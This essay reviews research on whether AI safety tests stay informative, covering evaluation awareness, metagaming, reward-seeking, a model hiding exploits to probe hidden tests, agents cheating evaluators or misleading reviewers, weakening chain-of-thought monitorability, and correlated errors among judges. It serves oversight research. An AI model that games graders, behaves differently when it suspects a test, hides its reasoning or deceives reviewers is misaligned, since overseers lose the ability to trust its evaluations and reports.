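Redwood doubts that these accidents are the main threat to monitorability and thinks spillover could easily matter more. Its researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering. If he is right, training on their answers would spill over into their thinking. Later models can also inherit the problem, since developers sometimes train them on text that earlier models wrote. Both effects could occur even if developers prevented every accident.

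### Tests that the model recognises

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. When models that would otherwise misbehave hold back because they suspect a test, more unsafe models pass, which lowers the likelihood ratio and makes the test less informative.

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, measured this effect in a project with OpenAI published in September 2025. The researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and counted how often it then took covert actions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and that inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

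Suppose a developer runs ten independent scenarios and passes a model only if it never acts covertly. A model that acts covertly in 24.2 per cent of scenarios would pass about 6 per cent of the time, and one that does so in 13.2 per cent would pass about 24 per cent of the time. If safe models always pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass for a safe model over a covertly acting one falls from about 16 to about 4.

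This makes the project's main results hard to interpret. The project used deliberative alignment to train models not to scheme, and measured whether covert actions became rarer. If this training also makes a model better at recognising the tests, some of the reduction could come from recognition and would disappear in real use. The edited transcripts show that recognition affects o3's behaviour, but not how much of the reduction it accounts for.

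Editing a model's reasoning works only when the model has written down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for unwritten suspicion in Mythos Preview by reading its activations. Apollo Research reports that one method found unwritten awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8 per cent. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in Anthropic's behavioural tests, the model suspected a test without writing so in about 29 per cent of transcripts. Different samples and tools may explain the gap, but a developer can't correct a test's results for awareness without knowing whether the rate is nearer 7 per cent or 29.

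### Reasoning about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, investigated where o3's awareness came from. They examined checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, included no alignment tasks, and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

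A broader habit, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, increased on both kinds of test. Metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. In one task, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer. In another, it was instructed not to use code, considered using it anyway, and then concluded that someone might inspect the conversation.

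As training went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. The researchers had to read extensively by hand to notice this. A monitor that searched for words like "test" and "grader" would have missed some of the model's reasoning about being judged.

Metagaming did not always improve behaviour. In a scenario where the model answers a survey privately and then has to supply a copy for a safety board, the model came to reason more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began. A model can also guess wrongly about what a test rewards. So awareness doesn't always inflate safety scores, and developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

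Later alignment training had mixed effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent of samples. On a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that in this last case the model may have learned either to act well for good reasons or to stop writing down its metagaming, and they were still working on a way to tell which.

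At least some of the rise may have a benign explanation. Apollo treats evaluation awareness as a by-product of more general reasoning about one's circumstances, which a model could develop without being rewarded for noticing tests. Alignment scenarios can be quite contrived, and a more capable model should find them easier to spot. Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation, since metagaming rose steadily on the falsified-records test while reasoning length stayed about the same. But a late checkpoint is both more capable and more heavily rewarded than an early one, so comparing them can't fully separate the effects of capability and reward.

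### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, come closer to separating reward-seeking models from models that share the developer's aims. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, both kinds of model behave alike, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from metagaming, since a model might reason at length about a grader and then ignore what it rewards.

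Researchers from Apollo and OpenAI changed models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that treated a false claim as fact. Stating the claim in a prompt would have taken less work, but a capable model may take that as a sign that it is being tested.

Each experiment used two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader rewards some feature *f* and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

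gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants it − rate of *f* when the other authority wants it

The other authority is included because of a problem in early trials. A model that learns only that graders like a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from the same capabilities training of o3. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, its preference between them changed comparatively little.

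They then made honesty conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

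Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise less often than the model had before reading any documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty. The gaps are therefore more meaningful than the rates themselves. But a developer who tested the late checkpoint while it believed that graders reward honesty would have seen it break the promise only 9 per cent of the time, and might have taken that as evidence that the model was honest. This could happen even if the developer had never used the promise test in training.

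The late checkpoint responded more strongly mostly to the grader. If general capability explained the increase, one might expect a stronger response to every authority the checkpoint had read about. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained the change.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Redwood Research had separately trained two models to hack their rewards on coding tasks. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its reward-hacking version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Here each reward-hacking model is compared with the model it was trained from, so the extra training is the likely cause of the increase.

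The trend over time comes from one training run, which had no safety training, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably. Finding no gap in a new model could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking, or that it didn't absorb the documents well enough. Future models may also detect that training has altered their beliefs.

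How a developer can protect a reserved test depends on what causes the awareness. If it comes from general capability, keeping the test out of training won't prevent it, and the developer needs tests that look more like real use. If it comes from rewards, changing the training might help, for instance by fixing tasks where the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want. Both causes probably contribute, and nobody has measured how much each does in a frontier model.

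### Three estimates from one set of attempts

A model that exploits its graders also affects tests of what it can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Developers and outside evaluators use such estimates to judge whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous.

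METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that set out the expected answer. METR obtained three estimates, depending on how it counted such attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
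|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting a cheat as a failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend when it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

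All three estimates also count any cheat that METR missed as a success. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate doesn't reflect only GPT-5.6 Sol's training.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of cheating and concealment, which suggested that it would also notice something worse. But METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It said that an ordinary test before release could not determine whether this had happened, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

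### GPT-6 Astra

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the document OpenAI published with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. When the monitor could see the whole context, Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

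The decline appeared when OpenAI asked Astra to hide its reasoning, but *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that its standard evaluations also found a decrease. Before Astra, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra includes more encouraging findings. The evidence that Astra can evade the company's monitors comes largely from tests that instruct it to do so. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and inferred that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That would fit Yan and Hewitt's experiments, where the hacks that left the least trace needed hardly any reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

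Part of the decline could come from the model's design rather than from training pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until no readable reasoning was left. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

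Astra's scores are also relevant to OpenAI's earlier accident. If OpenAI used similar evaluations in both cases, the test that gave a flat result for GPT-5.4 can detect a large loss of monitorability. That makes large damage to GPT-5.4 less likely, but it doesn't rule out the rare suppressed remarks that worried Redwood.

Astra's better behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI's tests may well have measured a real improvement in how reliably the model follows its restrictions. But METR's warning about fewer visible faults applies here, because OpenAI found fewer violations in a model whose reasoning reveals less when it misbehaves.

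## What repeated testing and fixing does to a safety test

A safety test can lose its value even if the model never recognises it and its scores never enter the reward. The developer only has to run the test, change the training in response to the result, and run it again. Developers do this all the time, because a test is of little use if its results never change anything.

### One test, many attempts

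Suppose a developer is preparing to release an office assistant and has a held-out test of 200 scenarios in which the assistant makes a mistake and can either tell the user or hide it. The model hides too many mistakes and fails. Engineers read the failures, notice that many involve spreadsheets, write a few thousand examples of an assistant admitting spreadsheet errors, and retrain the model. It fails again, this time mostly on emails, so they add examples about emails. After a few more rounds the model passes, and the developer reports that it passed a held-out honesty test.

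The engineers learned something about the test from each failure and passed it on to the model through the training examples they wrote, even though no scenario from the test entered the training data. The model may have learned to admit its mistakes in general, or only the kinds that the test contains.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 developers are in this position. Half start with an honest model, which always passes the test, and half with a dishonest one, which passes 10 per cent of the time. On the first attempt, 500 honest models and 50 dishonest ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 91 per cent chance of being honest.

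The 450 models that failed are all dishonest. Suppose each round of fixing makes 10 per cent of the failing models honest, teaches another 20 per cent to pass while staying dishonest, and leaves the rest failing. On the second attempt, 45 honest models and 90 dishonest ones pass for the first time. Of these newly passing models, 33 per cent are honest, and the proportion is the same at every later stage. The table also shows the results with the two rates swapped.

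| What the developer reports | Chance the model is honest, if fixes disguise twice as often as they repair | Chance the model is honest, if fixes repair twice as often as they disguise |
|---|---|---|
| It passed on the first attempt | 91% | 91% |
| It passed on a later attempt | 33% | 67% |
| It passed (every developer continues until the model passes) | 65% | 80% |

The fixing raised the share of honest models from 50 per cent to 65 or 80 per cent. But every model then passed the test, so passing added no evidence that a model was honest, and those figures are the new base rates. MacDermott's idealised developer avoided this problem by discarding each failed model and learning nothing from the failure.

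If the developer reports the number of attempts, readers can tell which row of the table applies, but not which column. The column depends on how often a fix repairs the model and how often it only hides the fault, and the model passes the test either way.

### Reasonable fixes that add up

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how this happens in the later stages of training a frontier model, when many things go wrong unexpectedly. Suppose reward hacking becomes common enough to hold back the model's capabilities. The developer can fix the faulty grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, or add training data meant to "overwrite" the behaviour. Apollo Research accepts that each such reaction can be entirely reasonable, but argues that together they form an optimisation process, which it calls meta-optimisation, and that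 enough of it risks running into Goodhart's law.

Repairing the grader is probably safer than overwriting data, which addresses only the behaviour the developer saw. If the record contains only "reward hacking found and fixed", readers cannot tell which fix the developer used.

Apollo is most concerned about signals that developers supposedly don't train against, above all the chain of thought (CoT). A developer who notices alarming reasoning might train the model on a set of nicer-looking chains of thought. Apollo argues that after enough rounds, this becomes "hard to distinguish from training directly against the CoT". The developer could still truthfully say that no grader had ever read the reasoning. Redwood's suggested audit of what the reward function receives would not detect this, because the information reaches the model through people's decisions.

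Apollo doesn't measure how many rounds of testing and fixing it takes to harm a test, and says that nobody currently knows which kinds of meta-optimisation are acceptable. It would like outsiders to review the developer's decisions, partly because developers have an incentive to play down how much meta-optimisation they have done. A team makes perhaps dozens of such decisions in a training run, far fewer than the updates made by gradient descent, which may limit the harm. But each decision could have a large effect, because an engineer who has read a single transcript can understand what the test checks for and write thousands of examples aimed at it.

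### The statistics of reusing a test

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an analyst repeatedly uses the same held-out data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulate this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was strong enough and had the same sign in both halves, then combined the 500 most promising into a classifier. No classifier can average better than 50 per cent on new coin flips, but this one scored over 63 per cent on the held-out half because the analyst had already used that half to choose the attributes.

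A question to the data is adaptive if it depends on the answers to earlier questions. "How does the retrained model score?" is adaptive whenever the previous score influenced the retraining. Suppose the test has *n* items, the developer asks *k* questions, and each answer is an average over the items. The largest error among the answers then grows roughly as follows:

questions fixed in advance: √(ln *k* / *n*)

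adaptive questions, exact answers: √(*k* / *n*)

adaptive questions, answers with added noise: *k*^(1/4) / √*n*

*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives the first two rates. The third follows from *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy* (2020), which shows that about √*k*/α² items are enough to keep every error below α. For a test with 1,000 items, the rates give these errors, in percentage points:

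| Number of questions | Fixed in advance | Adaptive, exact answers | Adaptive, noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 7 | 32 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 100 | 18 |

These figures ignore all constants, and the noisy column also ignores some logarithmic factors, so only the growth down each column means much. An error of 100 points means there is no guarantee. By the same rough calculation, keeping the error to 5 points over 100 adaptive questions takes 40,000 items if the answers are exact and 4,000 if they are noisy.

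Exact answers do so badly because they reveal the sample. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points out that an analyst who asks enough questions can reconstruct nearly the whole data set from the averages, and can then easily find a question on which the sample is misleading. Few developers would do this on purpose, and an ordinary series of fixes may do much less damage than the √(*k*/*n*) rate, which describes a bad case.

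Noise helps because it limits how much each answer reveals about any one item. Dwork and colleagues' own method, Thresholdout, also limits how often the analyst learns anything new. It compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that this average holds up. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out average with noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponential in *n*, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than *n*². In the coin-flip simulation, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50 per cent.

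A developer could use something like this for safety tests, but it would solve only part of the problem. The guarantees concern overfitting to a sample, meaning the gap between a model's score on these 1,000 items and its score on all the items the same process could have produced. They also assume that the items are independent draws from that process. Suppose the office assistant has learned to admit mistakes in spreadsheets and emails, as the test requires, but hides every other kind. It would do just as well on 200 fresh scenarios from the same source, and Thresholdout would correctly confirm its score, even though the test was measuring the wrong property. Evaluation awareness causes the same problem, because a model that recognises a style of scenario will recognise new examples of it.

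### Image benchmarks after years of reuse

In practice, even overfitting to a sample has been milder than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They drew pictures from the original sources and closely followed the original labelling procedures. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

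Those drops were smallest for the newest models. If overfitting had caused them, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had the most tuning behind them. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, while an older method without deep learning fell from 85.6 to 73.1. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder, but they can't rule out that any reuse of the original test causes the same fixed drop for every model.

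*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* similarly found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one held-out set, but the final ranking came from a second set that was used only once.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reuse did so little harm. Researchers may in effect pay attention only to results that beat the previous best, so most scores influence nobody. Or the models may be too similar to exploit the quirks of a test, because researchers train them in similar ways on the same fixed data. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops the second idea.

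Some of this reassurance should carry over to alignment tests. A developer who also keeps only clear improvements and makes a few dozen changes probably damages a 1,000-item test much less than the √(*k*/*n*) rate suggests. But the explanation based on similar models depends on fixed training data, and safety teams usually respond to a failed test by changing the data.

Researchers could rely on the old ImageNet test to tell which of two classifiers was better, but its estimate of how often a classifier would be right on new pictures was off by more than 10 points. Safety claims are often about absolute levels, such as how often a model hides its mistakes, and a reused test is a poorer guide to those than to rankings.

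A more basic difference between image tests and alignment tests is what they measure. A classifier that labels a picture of a dog correctly has done what its designers wanted, and it can't suspect that the picture is a test. The main risk was that classifiers had been fitted to particular pictures, and the new test sets checked for that. With alignment tests, the larger worry is that a model behaves well in the scenarios and badly elsewhere. The image results give some reason for that worry. Recht and colleagues made three versions of their ImageNet test from the same pool of correctly labelled pictures, changing only how much agreement from human labellers a picture needed to be included. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest version and the hardest. The gap between invented scenarios and real use is surely wider than the gap between those versions.

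### When AI agents do the testing and fixing

The number of attempts matters in all of this, and automation increases it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that, with little human involvement, reduces safety failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), an Anthropic project, went further and covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking.

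For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, and submitted the trained model to a separate evaluator. It then read the scores and the other agents' results and tried again. This is the same process as in the office-assistant example, but much faster, with roughly 150 scored attempts per failure.

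Success meant improving on three to five public benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated

share of the gap closed = (score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the corresponding root. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third gets 43 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 63. If any benchmark fails to improve, the total is zero. This makes it hard for an agent to win by exploiting the weaknesses of a single test.

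The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general capabilities, but the samples were so small that a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for a method to be rejected. On the instruction-following test, all ten winning methods scored lower than the original model, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but all ten methods are unlikely to have scored lower just by chance.

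Chen and colleagues gave their tests different roles.

| Test | What the agents knew | How the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks for each failure | The names and their scores, but none of the test items | As the target that the agents tried to improve |
| One held-out benchmark for each failure | That it existed, but not what it was | To check the top method, and to choose which leading method to test further |
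| Petri, in which a model invents scenarios and holds conversations to provoke bad behaviour | It played no part in the search | As the final test, which influenced no choices |

For all ten failures, the method with the highest benchmark score also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. The chosen methods did better than the original models on Petri in almost every comparison, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri results tended to improve as the agents' benchmark scores rose. This is the closest result here to Recht and colleagues' finding that progress on the old test carried over to the new one.

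When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise. They never saw the test items, so they can't simply have memorised them. More likely, one benchmark is too narrow a measure of something like deception, and statistical protection for a held-out set doesn't address that problem.

Some held-out benchmarks were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is working on, the held-out benchmark tested the model in a new setting where it used tools. For power seeking, it used other text-adventure games from the collection the agents were already working on. Success on the new games is good evidence against overfitting to particular games, but weaker evidence about how the model would behave outside games. Chen and colleagues also required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the others,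 so a fix for lying under pressure didn't have to stop a model from lying on instruction.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, against 20 per cent for human researchers. The humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy results. The benchmarks had about 200 items on average. If 150 equally good methods had independent errors on one benchmark of that size, luck alone would make the best look about 9 points better than it was. The real bias should be smaller, because every method was tested on the same items and the score combines several benchmarks.

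The agents sometimes cheated. One monitor read each method's code before it ran, and another reviewed the agents' full records afterwards. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan (some cases involved more than one of these). Only the resubmissions got near the top, and none of the reported methods came from cheating. A human developer who reruns a borderline safety test with a new random seed might not consider it cheating, but is doing much the same thing as the agents in those 26 cases.

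Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent could manipulate evaluations, overfit the held-out data, pick out favourable runs or tamper with the scoring. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even without such an agent, automated research could produce compelling results with unnoticed errors, leaving people wrongly confident that a model is aligned. The risk is greatest where people find it hard to judge the work. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already have benchmarks partly to avoid that difficulty, and they acknowledge that agents have no benchmark to work towards when a failure is new or rare.

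Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for it and tested over 50 solutions. With the best solution, which used about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint reached an alignment score of 65 per cent. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. To limit side effects, they rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested or made it refuse too many harmless requests.

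But the score came from Petri, which in the experiments on small models had been the final test and influenced no choices. Here, Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself. The 65 per cent therefore shows that 2,400 examples can greatly improve a strong model's score on Petri. Finding out how much of the improvement extends beyond Petri would require a test that had not guided the search.

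## Whether separate checks fail separately

Both main views about training on safety tests depend on having a spare check. That check is useful only if it catches unsafe models that pass the others, and keeping it out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it will.

### What another check adds

Suppose two checks each miss a share *p* of unsafe models. The share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

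Here *r* is the correlation between the checks' misses. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always miss the same models. The table shows what happens when each check misses 10 per cent of unsafe models. Its last column assumes that safe models pass every check.

| Correlation | Unsafe models that both checks miss | Chance that one check misses a model the other has missed | Likelihood ratio of passing both |
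|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10 |

One check alone has a likelihood ratio of 10. Adding an independent check raises it to 100, but adding one that has a correlation of 0.5 with the first raises it to less than 20. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) looks for overlapping failures among seven alignment techniques by comparing them on seven ways they could fail.

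### Programs that failed together

In the 1980s, software engineers argued about whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a majority vote among the programs decides the output. The Airbus A310 used a related method, with two programs, to control its slats and flaps. Engineers who calculated the reliability of such systems often assumed that the programs would fail independently.

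Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

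Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed.

The common faults involved programs from both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because compilers and testing catch one-off mistakes but miss common misconceptions. If so, checking the programs raised the proportion of remaining faults that were shared.

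Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students blamed the result on a casual programming process and inadequate testing. They pointed to their own study of six programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test for independence. They added that a NASA-led group had run the statistical test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The reply gives only one side of a bitter dispute, but the NASA group included one of the critics, which makes its result harder to dismiss.

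Voting made the system in Knight and Leveson's experiment much more reliable. The average program failed about 700 of the million tests, while the average majority vote of three programs failed about 40. Given the individual failure rates, the vote would have failed only about 1 test if the programs had failed independently. Anyone who had assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failures by a factor of more than 30.

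*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Across five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115. In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once. In 121 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those 121 pairs combined programs from different agent systems. A frequent mistake was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

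Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that it is a useful technique. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the total. The average for the other 47 was about 173, which isn't far above 131. Voting works well against a single bad program, since the others outvote it, but much less well against a mistake that many programs share.

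### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models as safety checks, and these models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Picking at random from the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In another collection of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice.

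Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those connections. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers.

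A developer who improves each check may also make the checks more alike. Suppose two judges each miss 10 per cent of unsafe models and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, so that both miss the same 2.8 per cent. If the developer replaces them with judges that each miss only 5 per cent but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 2.6 per cent, so halving each judge's error rate barely reduces the share of unsafe models that get past both.

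Adding more judges soon stops helping too. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, their combined votes are worth roughly this many independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language model judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 votes, even when they agreed unanimously. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

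Judges can also share errors with the model they are judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They measured how similar each judge was to each model by how far the two agreed beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51 per cent of the time and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

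As Kim and colleagues explain, a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. This can happen even if the judge has no preference for its own output. Using a judge from another company therefore helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model it is judging.

These experiments mostly test models' knowledge, and two models that share false beliefs about chemistry might not miss the same kinds of deception. The results are a reason to doubt that two safety judges are independent, but they don't give the value of *r* for two misalignment detectors.

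### Where the shared errors come from

The most obvious shared cause is pretraining data. Developers train language models on overlapping text, so a misconception common in that text can end up in many models. This may be why agents from different companies drew the same wrong circle.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, can also pass on mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public connection between the two. A shared reward model could have a similar effect. If it scores confident answers as if they were honest, a developer who uses it to train both a model and its judge may end up with a judge that approves the model's confident answers, whether or not they are honest. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel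 and colleagues isolated the effect of distillation or of a shared reward model, so it's hard to say how much either contributes.

A probe can have these problems even though it reads activations instead of text, because it is built from labeled examples. If the labels come from a language model judge, the probe may learn to repeat the judge's mistakes.

Checks can also share a mistaken description of good behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, with a rubric for each question that listed what a good answer should contain. One judge applied the rubrics to set the reward. Three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, evaluated the results and had no influence on training.

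These three judges preferred the trained model to the original on 86 per cent of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78 per cent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, and less than 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving out unwanted material. The judges came from three different companies, but they all approved worse answers because they were following the same rubrics, and a fourth judge using those rubrics would probably have done the same.

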